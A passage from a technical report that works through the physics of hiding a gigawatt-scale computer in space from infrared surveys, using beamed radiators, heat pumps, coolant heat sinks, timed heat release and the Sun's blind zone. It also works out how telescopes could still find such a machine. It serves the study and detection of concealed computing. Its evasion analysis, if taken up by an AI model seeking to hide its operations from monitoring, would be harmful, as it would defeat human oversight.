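Better optics cannot get around this result. A beam with less étendue would be brighter than the surface that produced it and could heat a target above the radiator's temperature. Heat would then flow from cold to hot without work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Real mirrors do worse than the formula. The University of Arizona's *Photon Snacks 11* (2022) lists absorption, aberration, diffraction, reflection losses and manufacturing errors among the reasons.

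The whole sky covers 4π steradians, so confining the heat to a fraction f of it takes an opening of a/(4f). For 1% of the sky, the opening must have 25 times the radiator's area. A black surface at 330 K emits 672 watts per square metre, so a 1 GW computer needs 1.5 square km of radiator and an opening of about 37 square km. That is a circle nearly 7 km across, and its beam extends 11.5 degrees to each side of the axis. (These figures, like the others in this section without a named source, are calculated here.)

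A full-length Winston cone for this beam would be about 20 km long, or about three times its width. Many small cones side by side would make a thin sheet but would need the same total mirror area, over 260 square km. Solar engineers usually shorten their cones because much of the reflector contributes little. A shortened cone also lets some rays out at wider angles, which is acceptable in a solar collector but would expose a hidden computer to observers outside the beam.

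A telescope inside the beam receives 100 times as much heat as it would if the computer radiated evenly in all directions, because the same gigawatt goes into a hundredth of the sky. The telescope can therefore detect the computer from ten times as far away.

### Pumping the heat to a higher temperature

A hotter radiator can be much smaller, and so can its opening. The chips cannot run at 1,000 K, but a heat pump (a machine that uses work to move heat from a cooler place to a hotter one, as a refrigerator does) could raise their heat to that temperature. For an ideal pump,

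heat delivered = heat removed × (hot temperature / cold temperature)

An ideal heat pump needs 2 GW of work to move 1 GW of heat from 330 K to 1,000 K. That work also becomes heat, so the radiator must emit 3 GW. At 1,000 K each square metre radiates 57 kilowatts, so the radiator needs only 0.053 square km, about 28 times less than at 330 K. The opening for a beam covering 1% of the sky shrinks from 37 square km to 1.3. A real pump would need more work and produce more heat.

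Solar panels cannot supply the work discreetly. A panel that converts a fifth of the light it absorbs produces four joules of heat for every joule of electricity. Pumping those four joules up to 1,000 K would take another eight joules of electricity, so adding panels makes the problem worse. The panels would have to be more than 67% efficient to power the pumping of their own heat.

The owner could let the solar panels radiate freely instead of sending their heat into the beam, but the beam would then hide only a fifth of the spacecraft's heat, even without a heat pump. With the pump, the panels would radiate 12 GW. A reactor avoids the large sunlit surface, but an inefficient one is no better. At the SP-100's efficiency of 4%, each watt of power for the pump would add 24 watts of reactor heat.

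### Why a laser cannot carry the heat away

A laser beam aimed into empty space can be far narrower than anything a warm radiator produces, but entropy prevents all of the heat from being turned into laser light. Heat Q at temperature T has an entropy of Q/T, so a gigawatt at 330 K carries about 3 million joules per kelvin of entropy every second. Wright points out that extracting work removes energy from a system but no entropy. An ideal laser beam is very close to pure work. Since entropy cannot be destroyed, some of the energy has to leave as ordinary heat to carry it away.

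The same accounting applies inside the laser. *Laser Entropy* (2017) describes how a maser, the microwave version of a laser, absorbs one hot photon and emits a maser photon and a cold "entropy sink" photon, which is waste heat.

The laser could carry a large share of the heat if the radiator were very cold. An ideal engine running between chips at 330 K and a radiator at 30 K would convert 91% of the heat into work, which a perfect laser could send away. The remaining 91 MW would carry all the entropy and would need a 30 K radiator with a surface of about 2,000 square km. An owner with such an engine would do better to feed the recovered power back to the chips.

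Lasers can cool solids, as long as the light gains more entropy than the solid loses. The solid absorbs the laser beam and glows at a slightly shorter wavelength, so the light going out carries more energy than the light coming in. *Solid-state Laser Cooling* (2025) recounts that the physicist Vavilov objected in 1945 that such cooling would break the limit on heat engines. Lev Landau settled the argument a year later by calculating the entropy of light.

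The heat leaves in the outgoing glow, which is disordered. The orderliness of the incoming laser light matters less than people had assumed. In *Photoluminescent cooling with incoherent light*, Ghonge, Kuno and Jankó (2023) calculated that light-emitting diodes or filtered sunlight could in principle cool a material almost as efficiently as a laser could.

Thermodynamics leaves a little room for improvement over a plain radiator. Wright's factor of 4/3 means that ordinary emission adds entropy to the light, which wastes some of the beam's capacity. An ideal device that added none could emit heat from a 330 K machine as light with the brightness of a 440 K surface, through an opening about a third as large and with no outside power. Approaching that limit would require something like the optical circulators Wright discusses, which make light take a different path in each direction.

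### General Atomics' waste basket

In the 1980s, the American company General Atomics considered a directional radiator for a small reactor. *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space* quotes the company's proposal for a thermal barrier around the reactor, "limiting radiation to one direction only", and calls the result a "radiator in a waste basket". The reactor would have supplied 6 kW of electricity, and its heat would have left in a cone about 90 degrees wide.

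The proposal belonged to the company's STAR-C programme. The *Space Solar Power Review* (1991) describes STAR-C as a solid core that radiates heat onto surrounding plates, which generate electricity directly. It had no coolant loop and needed only a small radiator, which would have made it a good candidate for a basket. But it became increasingly heavy above about 50 kW of electricity.

Hafemeister gave four reasons to think that observers would still find such a device:

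- Satellites in higher orbits would pass through the beam.
- The directional radiator would be less efficient, and would increase the satellite's cross-section by about a factor of ten. Telescopes like those on Maui could easily see the difference in visible light.
- No mirror can aim a reactor's gamma rays.
- A rocket or the Space Shuttle could inspect the satellite from close by.

Hafemeister does not derive the factor of ten, but étendue gives a similar figure. For a cone 90 degrees wide, sin²θ is one half, so the opening must have twice the radiator's area. A sphere with the same radiating area has a cross-section a quarter of that area, so the opening is eight times as large as the sphere's cross-section. For a beam covering 1% of the sky, it is about 100 times as large.

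Three of the four objections also apply to a computer, and the fourth, gamma rays, would apply if the computer ran on a reactor. A cone this wide covers 15% of the sky, which makes the first objection especially strong. A narrower beam would weaken the first objection but strengthen the second.

### DampOctopus's ship

The most detailed public design for a directional radiator comes from a comment on Naval Gazing, a blog mainly about warships at sea. In January 2020, a commenter called DampOctopus described a stealth warship in the blog's *Open Thread 44*. The blog's host, who writes as "bean", had doubted that stealth in space was practical.

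The ship is a disc that flies edge-on to the Sun. Mirrored Winston cones cover one face, and light guides connect them to a tungsten radiator in the middle, which runs at 3,695 K, just below its melting point. A reactor with a core of uranium vapour at 10,000 K powers the ship. The ship drifts from the asteroid Vesta to Earth over 810 days with a weak ion engine, so it produces only about 3.4 watts of waste heat per kilogram. At 3,695 K, tungsten emits more than 10 million watts per square metre, so each square metre of opening needs only a third of a square centimetre of radiator behind it. DampOctopus calculated a beam of 0.0001 steradians, or 0.0008% of the sky, which is correct for the stated assumptions.

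Those assumptions include perfect mirrors, an ideal power plant, and outer surfaces cooled to 2.7 K to match the microwave background. Bean concentrated on the last. Near Earth, sunlight delivers more than a kilowatt per square metre. If 1% of the disc's surface absorbed it and the heat spread evenly, the disc would warm to 115 K. Heat from the interior would leak through the insulation and warm it further.

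Bean was right that turning the disc edge-on to the Sun would not be enough. Seen from Earth's distance, the Sun is half a degree wide, so even with perfect alignment, half of it shines on each face at a grazing angle. That sunlight alone would keep a flat black disc at about 70 K.

DampOctopus agreed that the hull would need active cooling, and that pumping heat from 2.7 K to 3,695 K would take an enormous amount of work. Even an ideal pump would deliver about 1,400 joules to the radiator for each joule it removed from the hull. DampOctopus proposed an alternative that would take less energy, a long hull pointing at the Sun with a slanted mirror on the sunward end to reflect sunlight away in a cone half a degree wide. The rest of the hull could then cool to about 50 K, like the shaded side of the Webb telescope.

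Bean replied that Webb's sunshield sheds heat by radiating freely from its hot side, which a hidden ship cannot do. DampOctopus first assumed the mirror would reflect more than 99.9% of sunlight, but later corrected this to about 98% for silver, because better mirrors work only over narrow bands of wavelengths. The correction raises the estimate of absorbed sunlight at least twentyfold.

The two also disagreed about whether the cooling system could remove heat as fast as it was produced. Bean argued that every imperfection produces heat, and that pumping it out takes energy that produces more heat. DampOctopus was less worried about the hull than about losses inside the power plant, and called the power and cooling system thermodynamically possible but "wildly optimistic".

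Even so, the design partly changed Bean's mind. Bean had objected that a two-year voyage was too slow to be useful in a war, and DampOctopus recalculated for a 150-day trip. The faster ship needs much more power, which widens the beam to 0.16% of the sky. Bean called this "by far and away the best argument I've seen for stealth", but still doubted that anyone could pump so much heat. Bean found a hull at 120 to 150 K more believable, and later agreed that stealthy defences make more sense than stealthy attackers, because a machine with plenty of time can keep its emissions low.

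A computer also has plenty of time, but its waste heat starts at perhaps 330 K, while the ship's comes from a 10,000 K reactor and is already hot enough for the tungsten radiator. Pumping 1 GW of the computer's heat up to 3,695 K would take 10 GW of work, and a reactor as efficient as DampOctopus's would add nearly 7 GW of its own waste heat. The installation would therefore shed 18 GW to hide a 1 GW computer. With a 0.0008% beam, its opening would cover about 53 square km.

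### Heat that misses the beam

Mirrors absorb a little of the light that strikes them, warm up and radiate the absorbed energy in other directions. The Next Web (2022), citing NASA's material on the Webb telescope, gives the share of infrared light that common mirror metals reflect. The table shows how the unreflected light would affect a directional radiator if each ray struck a mirror once and the mirrors radiated the absorbed heat equally in all directions.

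| Mirror | Reflects | Heat leaked by a 1 GW computer | Brightness outside the beam falls by | Detection range falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | up to 99% | 10 MW | 100 times | 10 times |
| Silver | up to 95% | 50 MW | 20 times | 4.5 times |
| Aluminium | 85% | 150 MW | 7 times | 2.6 times |

With gold mirrors, the computer would look as bright from outside the beam as a 10 MW computer without mirrors. A survey as sensitive as WISE would detect this leaked heat from about 0.3 AU, and Webb would detect it from 12 AU. If the light struck the mirrors twice, about twice as much would leak.

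Heat pumps make the leak worse because they add to the heat that reaches the mirrors, which absorb a share of it. For the 18 GW installation, a 1% loss is 180 MW. The same computer and reactor would emit about 1.6 GW without any concealment, so the concealment equipment would reduce the brightness outside the beam only ninefold and the detection range only threefold.

These factors count heat at all wavelengths. If 10 MW spread evenly over a black backing as large as the 37 square km opening, the backing would settle at about 47 K. Its emission would peak at 62 micrometres, and neither WISE nor Webb would detect much of it. An owner far from the Sun could therefore hide the heat from mid-infrared telescopes better than the table indicates, but not from a telescope designed for colder objects.

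Scattering is harder to deal with. Scratches, dust and edges deflect some of the radiator's light out of the beam without absorbing it, so it keeps the spectrum of a 330 K surface. If a thousandth of the heat escaped this way, mid-infrared telescopes would receive as much light as from a bare 1 MW computer.

Laboratory devices leak much more than that. Fan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Directional thermal emission and display using pixelated non-imaging micro-optics*, made a sheet of silver-coated reflectors, each 70 micrometres wide and 90 high, with a black emitter at the bottom. They printed the reflectors in plastic and deposited the silver at a slant so that it missed the emitter. The reflectors were designed to confine heat to within 15 degrees of the perpendicular. Averaged over wavelengths from 5 to 20 micrometres, the sheet emitted more than 80% as much heat as a blackbody straight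 ahead and about 10% as much at 40 degrees. A second version narrowed the beam to 11 degrees, or about 1% of the sky, with a peak emissivity of 0.76.

An eightfold contrast hides less heat than it seems to, because the bright beam is narrow and the faint emission fills the rest of the hemisphere. If the 15-degree sheet emits 10% in all directions outside its beam, about 60% of its heat misses the beam. The sheet also emits much less in total than a black surface of the same size, so a computer of fixed power would need six to seven times the area. At an angle of 40 degrees, this larger sheet would be about two-thirds as bright as the black radiator. Fan and colleagues were not trying to hide a fixed amount of heat, and larger mirrors could well perform better, but nobody seems to have shown a loss as low as 1% in a device of this kind.

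In *Directional thermal emission enables efficient energy savings*, Pan, Yi and colleagues (2026) placed a 3 cm square emitter opposite an absorber of the same size, 3 cm away, in a vacuum chamber. With ordinary black surfaces, 20% of the emitted heat reached the absorber. An emitter that favoured angles within 40 degrees doubled this to 40%, but the other 60% still missed the absorber. When both surfaces were directional, keeping the absorber warm took 68% less power.

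The owner could cool the mirrors and pump the absorbed heat back to the radiator. ToughSF assumes that a cooler holding a surface at 4 K weighs 20 kg for each watt it removes. At that rate, removing 10 MW would require 200,000 tonnes of coolers, though keeping the mirrors warmer than 4 K would require less. ToughSF concedes that flat radiators emit some heat sideways, and that each successive attempt to reduce this adds mass and lowers efficiency for a smaller gain.

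ToughSF's preferred alternative is to put the spacecraft behind a cold plate like Webb's sunshield and let it radiate freely from the other side. The plate is easier to cool than a whole hull, but it hides the ship from observers in at most one hemisphere. Extending its edges around the ship would protect more directions but leave less sky to radiate into, so the radiators would have to be larger or hotter, which is the same tradeoff that étendue imposes on the cones.

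### The chance that someone is in the beam

In the Naval Gazing thread in March 2020, John Schilling, who had made the 1998 Usenet calculation, said that a ship cannot hide its rocket exhaust simply by keeping its engine pointed away from the enemy, because any serious opponent would have scattered sensors widely. The same objection applies to a beam of heat.

If a beam covers a fraction f of the sky and n sensors lie in random directions from the computer, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. A beam that covers 1% of the sky has a 37% chance of missing 100 sensors and about a 1% chance of missing 460. The next table gives this chance for the designs above, assuming that any sensor in the beam is close enough to detect it.

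| Beam | Share of sky | Sensors for an even chance of a hit | Sensors for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Atomics' cone | 15% | 5 | 30 |
| 1 GW computer with a 37 sq km opening | 1% | 69 | 460 |
| DampOctopus's 150-day ship | 0.16% | 430 | 2,900 |
| DampOctopus's 810-day ship | 0.0008% | 87,000 | 580,000 |

These odds apply to a single moment, but everything in orbit moves. Bean asked DampOctopus how the ship could stay edge-on to the Sun without sweeping its beam across the sky. If a beam covering 1% of the sky lay in the plane of the computer's orbit and turned once per orbit to keep the same angle to the Sun, it would sweep a band covering 20% of the sky. About 21 randomly placed sensors, instead of 460, would then give a 99% chance of a hit.

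DampOctopus's answer was to mount the cones on pivots and keep the beam pointing in a fixed direction. There is a simpler solution for a machine that stays in one orbit around the Sun. If the disc lies flat in the plane of its orbit, it is always edge-on to the Sun, and its beam always points at the same patch of sky, at right angles to that plane. Most spacecraft and all the planets stay close to the plane of Earth's orbit, so a computer that orbited in that plane would rarely, if ever, shine on them. (Aiming the beam at the Sun or a planet is another possibility, with problems of its own.)

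An owner who chooses the beam's direction can therefore do better than chance, but only against sensors whose positions are known or predictable. Observers could respond by putting telescopes into steeply tilted orbits that pass above and below the plane of the planets. If a telescope moved full circle around the computer's sky in a year, it would take about three weeks to cross the middle of a 1% beam. A telescope surveying as slowly as WISE would probably be pointed elsewhere during the crossing, but NEO Surveyor's two-week cycle would give it a much better chance of observing the computer in that time, if the computer lay within its survey area.

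Distance would give the owner little protection, because the beam is so bright. A telescope as sensitive as WISE, if it were inside a beam covering 1% of the sky, could detect the 1 GW computer from about 32 AU, which is farther than Neptune is from the Sun. The beamed heat is detectable from ten times as far away as unbeamed heat, so even though the beam is narrow, the volume of space from which the telescope could detect the computer is ten times larger. If sensors were spread evenly through that volume, narrowing the beam would increase the number that could detect the computer.

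## Heat sinks and evaporating coolant

A heat sink is material that stores heat by warming, melting or evaporating. Unlike a directional radiator, which emits heat in a direction where observers are thought unlikely, a heat sink keeps the heat on board, so the outside of the spacecraft can stay cold while the computer runs.

The simplest way for a spacecraft to store heat is to warm a material, but most materials absorb little heat this way. A kilogram of water absorbs about 4,200 joules for each degree it warms. Melting absorbs more heat at a fixed temperature, because the energy goes into breaking up the solid, and evaporation usually absorbs even more. But the gas takes up far more room than the liquid, so in practice the spacecraft has to vent it and loses the coolant.

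In *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space*, Hafemeister considered using ice to hide a reactor built to power a beam weapon or rail gun in short bursts. A reactor that supplies 100 MW of electricity for 100 seconds delivers 10¹⁰ joules, and at about 10% efficiency it also produces roughly 10¹¹ joules of waste heat. Hafemeister thought that heating a large mass without melting it would be "very ineffective", but that about 300 tonnes of melting ice could absorb all the waste heat. The owner would still have to test the bulky, full-size system in space without anyone noticing it.

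A 1 GW computer produces 10¹¹ joules in 100 seconds, so the same 300 tonnes would hide its heat for less than two minutes. The table compares ice with other materials. The hydrogen and helium figures come from ToughSF. *Development of Encapsulated Lithium Hydride Thermal Energy Storage for Space Power Systems* (Morris, Foote and Olszewski, 1987) gives the figure for lithium hydride, a salt-like compound of lithium and hydrogen. The rest are standard reference values. The tonnages and other figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.

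| Material and process | Temperature | Heat absorbed per kg | Mass for one day at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, melting | 273 K | 0.33 million joules | 260,000 tonnes |
| Water, warming | 273 to 300 K | 0.11 million | 760,000 tonnes |
| Water, evaporating | 300 K | 2.4 million | 35,000 tonnes |
| Lithium metal, melting | 454 K | 0.43 million | 200,000 tonnes |
| Lithium metal, evaporating | about 1,600 K | about 20 million | 4,300 tonnes |
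| Lithium hydride, melting | 956 K | 2.6 million | 33,000 tonnes |
| Liquid hydrogen, boiling | 22 K | 0.45 million | 190,000 tonnes |
| Liquid hydrogen, boiling and warming | 22 to 300 K | 3.9 million | 22,000 tonnes |
| Liquid helium, evaporating | 2.2 K | 0.02 million | 4.2 million tonnes |

Hydrogen is the best of the coolants considered here that work at or below the temperature of the chips. Most of the heat it can absorb goes into warming the cold gas, so a design that vents the gas at 22 K wastes nearly nine-tenths of the hydrogen's cooling capacity.

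The required mass grows in proportion to the running time:

| Running time at 1 GW | Ice | Liquid hydrogen warmed to 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 260,000 tonnes | 22,000 tonnes |
| 30 days | 7.8 million tonnes | 660,000 tonnes |
| One year | 94 million tonnes | 8 million tonnes |

Hydrogen is so light that a year's supply of either material would fill a sphere about 600 metres across. An owner might find that much ice in an asteroid, but would otherwise have to bring it.

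These masses account only for the heat from the chips. A reactor powering the computer would release another 2.3 GW of waste heat if it turned 30% of its heat into electricity, as ToughSF assumes. Solar panels would also have to stay cold, or their heat would reveal the computer.

### Storing heat at a higher temperature

Lithium and lithium hydride melt at temperatures that would destroy the chips, though they look attractive in the first table. A heat pump would have to raise the chips' heat to those temperatures, and the heat from the pump's own work would use up some of the sink's capacity, just as it adds to the load on a hot radiator.

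With chips at 330 K and lithium hydride at 956 K, even an ideal heat pump delivers 2.9 times the heat it removes. Each kilogram of lithium hydride absorbs 2.6 million joules, but only 0.9 million of those come from the chips. That is still nearly three times as much chip heat per kilogram as ice absorbs, but the pump needs 1.9 GW of power to cool a 1 GW computer. Melting lithium metal has no advantage over ice once the pump's work is included. Evaporating lithium at 1,600 K removes about 4 million joules of chip heat per kilogram, but hydrogen can remove that much without a pump.

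Heating hydrogen beyond the chips' temperature brings diminishing returns for the same reason. At 330 K, the computer needs about 20,000 tonnes of hydrogen a day. Heating the gas to 700 K with an ideal heat pump cuts this to 11,000 tonnes and takes about 220 MW. Heating it to 3,000 K cuts this to 6,000 tonnes, but the pump uses 1.9 GW, and a 30% efficient reactor powering it would produce another 4.4 GW of waste heat. The ToughSF post says hydrogen can absorb more than 13 million joules per kilogram when heated to 700 K, but the heat capacity it uses implies about 10 million.

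Cold hydrogen could instead serve as the cold side of an engine that turns some of the chips' heat back into electricity, as a cold radiator could. With an ideal engine, a 1 GW computer would need only about a quarter as much new power, but it would still use roughly 5,000 tonnes of hydrogen a day, or nearly 2 million tonnes a year. A real engine would save less.

### The Hydrogen Steamer and its successor

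The best-known design for a spacecraft that hides by boiling coolant is the "Hydrogen Steamer", which ToughSF published in 2016 and credits largely to Isaac Kuo. It is a black needle 3 metres wide and 2.4 km long that carries about 1,150 tonnes of liquid hydrogen and points its nose at the Sun. Hydrogen flowing through pipes keeps the outer shell at about 21 K, and the warm equipment sits in an inner shell. The boiled hydrogen passes through a solar-heated furnace and into a very wide nozzle, where it expands and cools before leaving.

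The design is for a warship waiting quietly near Earth. While the ship drifts, its reactor supplies 1 kW of electricity and releases about 2 kW of waste heat. ToughSF says the ship could run its small engine for up to 161 years. But according to the same post, each kilowatt of heat boils 2.24 grams of hydrogen a second at 22 K. At that rate, 2 kW would use up the hydrogen supply in about eight years.

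Sunlight would make the hydrogen run out much sooner still. As with DampOctopus's disc, some sunlight grazes the sides of the hull even when the needle is perfectly aligned with the Sun. Near Earth, the hull's 23,000 square metres of black surface would absorb about 30 kW, fifteen times the heat from the equipment. Keeping the hull cold would then use up the hydrogen in about six months.

ToughSF followed this design in 2018 with a shorter craft, 10 metres wide and 160 metres long. It carries 888 tonnes of liquid helium and 400 tonnes of hydrogen slush, and its electronics use 1 kW. Most of its heat load is the 107 kW of sunlight its nose absorbs near Earth. Evaporating helium can cool the whole hull to 2.17 K, but this uses 5.14 kg per second. Another mode uses hydrogen and lets the nose warm to 14 K. On long voyages, the craft saves coolant by unrolling radiators made of extremely fine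 wire.

The next table gives ToughSF's claims. The 2018 post uses the faulty range formula discussed earlier, including for the Steamer.

| Design | Temperature | Claimed endurance | Claimed range, 2-metre telescope | Claimed range, 10-metre telescope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen Steamer | 21 K | 161 years | 21,000 km | |
| Successor, helium | 2.17 K | 2 days | 4 km (front), 14 km (side) | 21 km (front), 68 km (side) |
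| Successor, hydrogen | 14 K at the nose | 20 days | 2,000 km | 10,000 km |
| Wire radiators for 10 kW | 30 K | unlimited | | 25,300 km |

The 21,000 km detection range for the Steamer is far too low because it comes from comparing the signal with the sky's whole brightness instead of its random variation. With that corrected and ToughSF's figures for the hull and the sky unchanged, a 2-metre telescope with perfect far-infrared detectors would detect the Steamer from about 900,000 km in one second. That is more than twice the distance to the Moon, so a craft orbiting close to Earth would be well within range. Real detectors would have a shorter range.

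In the helium mode, the hull is at 2.17 K, which is colder than the microwave background behind it. It emits only about 40% as much as the background, so it would look like a faint dark spot, although ToughSF describes the mode as perfect stealth. A telescope able to measure a change of one millijansky at a wavelength of 2 millimetres could detect the hull from the side at about 18,000 km, compared with the 68 km in the table. Very few telescopes would be likely to pass that close, so the mode might still work for two days.

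Neither design could hide a large computer. If the Steamer had to absorb 1 GW, its hydrogen would last about nine minutes if vented at 22 K, or 75 minutes if warmed to 300 K first. Under the same load, the successor's hydrogen would last three minutes and its helium 18 seconds. The wire radiators weigh 26 tonnes for 10 kW, so radiating 1 GW would take 2.6 million tonnes of them.

A larger ship can carry a bigger tank, which has less surface for each tonne of coolant, so sunlight boils away a smaller share of it. This helps a warship whose main heat load is sunlight. But a computer generates its own heat, and a thousand times as much computing needs a thousand times as much coolant, whatever the shape of the tank. Running a 1 kW computer for a year takes only 8 tonnes of hydrogen, plus enough to absorb the heat from sunlight and the power source.

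### Whether vented gas is visible

In the 1980s, American engineers considered venting coolant on a much larger scale for the space weapons of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Marshall (1989), in *A Review of Gas-Cooled Reactor Concepts for SDI Applications*, concluded that power systems that vent their coolant have "an overwhelming mass advantage" over sealed ones in long engagements. It was still unclear whether the exhaust was acceptable. The National Research Council warned in *Advanced Power Sources* (1989) that chemically reacting or ionised gas could glow and make a weapons platform easier to detect. It also mentioned the "snow flakes" that formed around Apollo spacecraft, and said that gas lingers longer around a vehicle at high altitude, where there is little air to disperse it.

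The weapons in those studies would have vented between 7.5 and about 100 kg of hydrogen a second, for minutes at a time. A 1 GW computer cooled by hydrogen would vent about 250 kg a second continuously. If it evaporated water instead, it would release about 400 kg of steam a second.

Comets show how visible that much steam would be. Sunlight breaks water molecules apart, and the freed hydrogen atoms scatter ultraviolet light at a wavelength called Lyman-alpha. The SWAN camera on the SOHO spacecraft, between Earth and the Sun, maps the whole sky at this wavelength. *Water Production of Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS from SOHO/SWAN Observations after Perihelion* (Combi, Mäkinen and colleagues, 2025) used its images to measure how much water the comet was losing. On 12 November 2025, when the comet was releasing about 7,000 kg a second, its hydrogen cloud appeared about 16 million km long. By early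 December the estimates had fallen to between about 230 and 1,200 kg a second, and SWAN was still detecting the cloud from more than 1.8 AU away.

The steam from a 1 GW computer falls within that range. The researchers already knew where the comet was, and the December estimates varied greatly from day to day, so SWAN might not reveal an unknown source of the same strength. More sensitive telescopes can detect weaker sources. Xing, Oset and colleagues (2025), in *Water Production Rates of the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, reported that the Swift space telescope had detected about 40 kg of water a second from the comet when it was 2.9 AU from the Sun. A computer using about 100 MW would evaporate that much. A steam-cooled computer could therefore be surrounded by a cloud millions of kilometres wide even if its hull were cold.

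Hydrogen gas is much harder to detect. When the interstellar object 'Oumuamua passed through the solar system in 2017, its path departed slightly from the one gravity alone would produce, but telescopes found no gas around it. One proposed explanation is that it was releasing hydrogen. *Constraints on the Occurrence of 'Oumuamua-Like Objects* (Levine, Cabot and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 calculation by Seligman and Laughlin that hydrogen ice on about 6% of the surface could explain both the change in path and the lack of detected gas. Ultraviolet sunlight would split the molecules into atoms that SWAN could in principle record, but this takes about 100 days. By then the gas would have spread over tens of millions of kilometres and would be hard to distinguish from the hydrogen already drifting between the planets. ToughSF's claim that expanded hydrogen exhaust is undetectable is therefore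 reasonable for a small ship, but less certain for a computer that vents 250 kg a second for years.

Escaping gas pushes on the object that releases it, even if the gas is invisible. *Acceleration of 1I/'Oumuamua from radiolytically produced H2 in H2O ice* (2023) uses this push to calculate how much hydrogen 'Oumuamua must have lost. The object's mass times its acceleration equals the mass of gas released per second, multiplied by the gas's speed and by the share of its momentum that points in one direction. If a 1 GW computer carrying a year's supply of hydrogen vented it all in one direction at room temperature, it would accelerate around fifteen times as much as 'Oumuamua did at Earth's distance from the Sun. Astronomers tracking the computer as an asteroid would notice this acceleration. The owner could avoid it by venting equally in opposite directions.

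### Computing in bursts and releasing the heat later

A heat sink that keeps its coolant can be reused. For example, the computer can melt ice while it runs, and a radiator can refreeze the water later, when the owner thinks nobody is watching.

Morris and colleagues designed a heat store for a space weapon to save weight. The weapon would use 300 MW of electricity for 500 seconds of each 6,000-second orbit, and its power plant would produce 900 MW of waste heat. Small balls of lithium hydride in steel shells would absorb the heat by melting, then release it over the rest of the orbit. The waste heat would be hot enough to melt the lithium hydride without a heat pump. The store would weigh between 108 and 168 tonnes, depending on the design. In early tests, a small steel can of lithium hydride survived four cycles of melting and freezing, but its walls were about seven times as thick as the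 design required.

Spreading 500 seconds of heat over the remaining 5,500 lowers the radiated power from 900 MW to about 82 MW, which cuts a telescope's detection range by a factor of 3.3. This helps a weapon, which has to deliver its power all at once, but a computer usually doesn't have to. A computer running steadily at a twelfth of the power would do the same work and emit the same total heat in each orbit, with a twelfth as many chips and no heat store.

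Storing heat is more useful for choosing when to radiate it. Suppose the owner knows that NEO Surveyor will observe the computer's part of the sky four times over nine hours and then not return for about two weeks. Absorbing 1 GW for those nine hours would melt 97,000 tonnes of ice. The radiator could release that heat over the next two weeks by running less than 3% above its normal power, so the computer would be hardly any brighter.

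Switching the computer off for nine hours would be simpler and would reduce its work by less than 3%. This would suit a computer with a reactor. If the computer were solar-powered, its owner would also have to turn the panels edge-on to the Sun.

Releasing stored heat quickly makes a computer detectable from farther away. If a 1 GW computer stored a day's heat and radiated it all in 20 minutes, the length of the burn in Haaheim's example, it would emit 72 GW. It would need nearly 160 square km of radiating surface at 300 K. A survey as sensitive as WISE could detect the release from about 27 AU, compared with 3.2 AU for the same computer radiating steadily.

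All of these schemes depend on knowing when every capable telescope is looking elsewhere. If the sensors are scattered through space and observe at unknown times, the owner does best to radiate at a constant rate, because releasing the heat over a shorter time makes detection more likely. Emitting the same heat in half the time doubles the power, which makes the volume of space from which a telescope can detect it 2.8 times as large. The release lasts half as long, so the expected number of detections rises by about 40%.

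## Radiating toward the Sun or a planet, or into an asteroid

A beam of heat aimed at empty sky is safe only while nobody has a telescope in it. The owner could instead aim the heat at the Sun, since few telescopes can look in that direction, or at a planet that would absorb it. Another possibility is to bury the computer in an asteroid and let the rock take up the heat. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculated here from standard values for the Sun, the planets and rock.)

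### The blind zone around the Sun

An infrared telescope has to stay cold, so it must keep sunlight off its optics. *Space-Based Infrared Near-Earth Asteroid Survey Simulation* names the Sun as the main limit on where such a telescope can point. Early infrared spacecraft pointed no closer than about 60° from the Sun, largely because that simplified the cooling design, and the paper estimates that careful design could reduce this to 40°. NEO Surveyor will point as close as 45°. Mainzer and colleagues describe its sunshade, which is 6.15 metres long and helps keep the telescope below 57 K and its main infrared detectors below 40 K.

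Telescopes on the ground can observe near the Sun only in twilight. The Rubin Observatory in Chile has a survey of this region, but in its first year the survey runs only every fourth morning, in a reduced test mode, according to *Nordic-based observations of binary asteroid (163693) Atira* (2026). Spacecraft that study the Sun also observe this part of the sky. *Polarimeter to Unify the Corona and Heliosphere (PUNCH)* (2025) describes a NASA mission that observes it continuously and should detect asteroids there. But PUNCH works in visible light, so it would record the sunlight a computer reflected and not the heat it emitted.

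An asteroid that gives off about 2 GW of heat went unnoticed near the Sun until 27 September 2025, when the astronomer Scott Sheppard found it. The asteroid, 2025 SC79, circles the Sun in 128 days. Carnegie Science's *Fast-moving asteroid found in Sun's glare* reports that it is only the second known object with an orbit inside that of Venus, and *Astronomers discover 2nd fastest asteroid in the solar system* gives its length as about 700 metres. A body that size, at half Earth's distance from the Sun, absorbs about 2 GW of sunlight and radiates it again as heat.

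A computer could stay in the blind zone permanently. Anything on a circular orbit within 0.7 AU of the Sun always appears less than 45° from the Sun as seen from Earth. So does anything that shares Earth's orbit but stays more than 90° ahead of or behind Earth, which is half of the orbit. NEO Surveyor would never observe a computer in either region, even if it radiated 1 GW in all directions.

This protection lasts only as long as all the good infrared telescopes are near Earth. *Survey Simulations of a New Near-Earth Asteroid Detection System* (2015) compared a telescope near Earth with one that would trail Venus and look outward, up to 75° from the point opposite the Sun. Mainzer and colleagues report that such studies rated the two sites about equal for finding asteroids, although a telescope trailing Venus could send back far less data. Such a telescope would regularly pass the half of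 Earth's orbit that NEO Surveyor cannot observe.

A computer in the blind zone can radiate in any direction. A computer outside it could hide by aiming its heat at the Sun. Suppose a computer at Earth's distance from the Sun confines its heat to a cone that extends 10° to each side of the Sun, covering 0.8% of the sky. A telescope at the same distance on the far side of the Sun would have to look within 10° of the Sun to detect the computer. Only telescopes between the computer and the Sun would have an easy view, and few telescopes are there.

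### Sunlight comes back up the beam

Because light paths run both ways, mirrors that send a radiator's heat toward the Sun also collect sunlight and deliver it to the radiator. By the étendue rule, a cone of half-angle θ concentrates sunlight by

concentration = 1 / sin²θ

For 10°, sin θ is 0.174 and its square is 0.030, so the concentration is about 33. Sunlight at Earth's distance carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so the radiator receives about 45,000 watts per square metre but emits only 672 at 330 K. A black radiator would warm until it emitted as much as it received, at about 945 K, and the chips would fail well below that temperature.

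The owner would in effect have built a solar furnace. *Réflexions sur la puissance motrice du Soleil* (2026), a French article on the physics of solar power, notes that existing solar plants concentrate sunlight by a factor of about 1,000 and exceed 800 °C.

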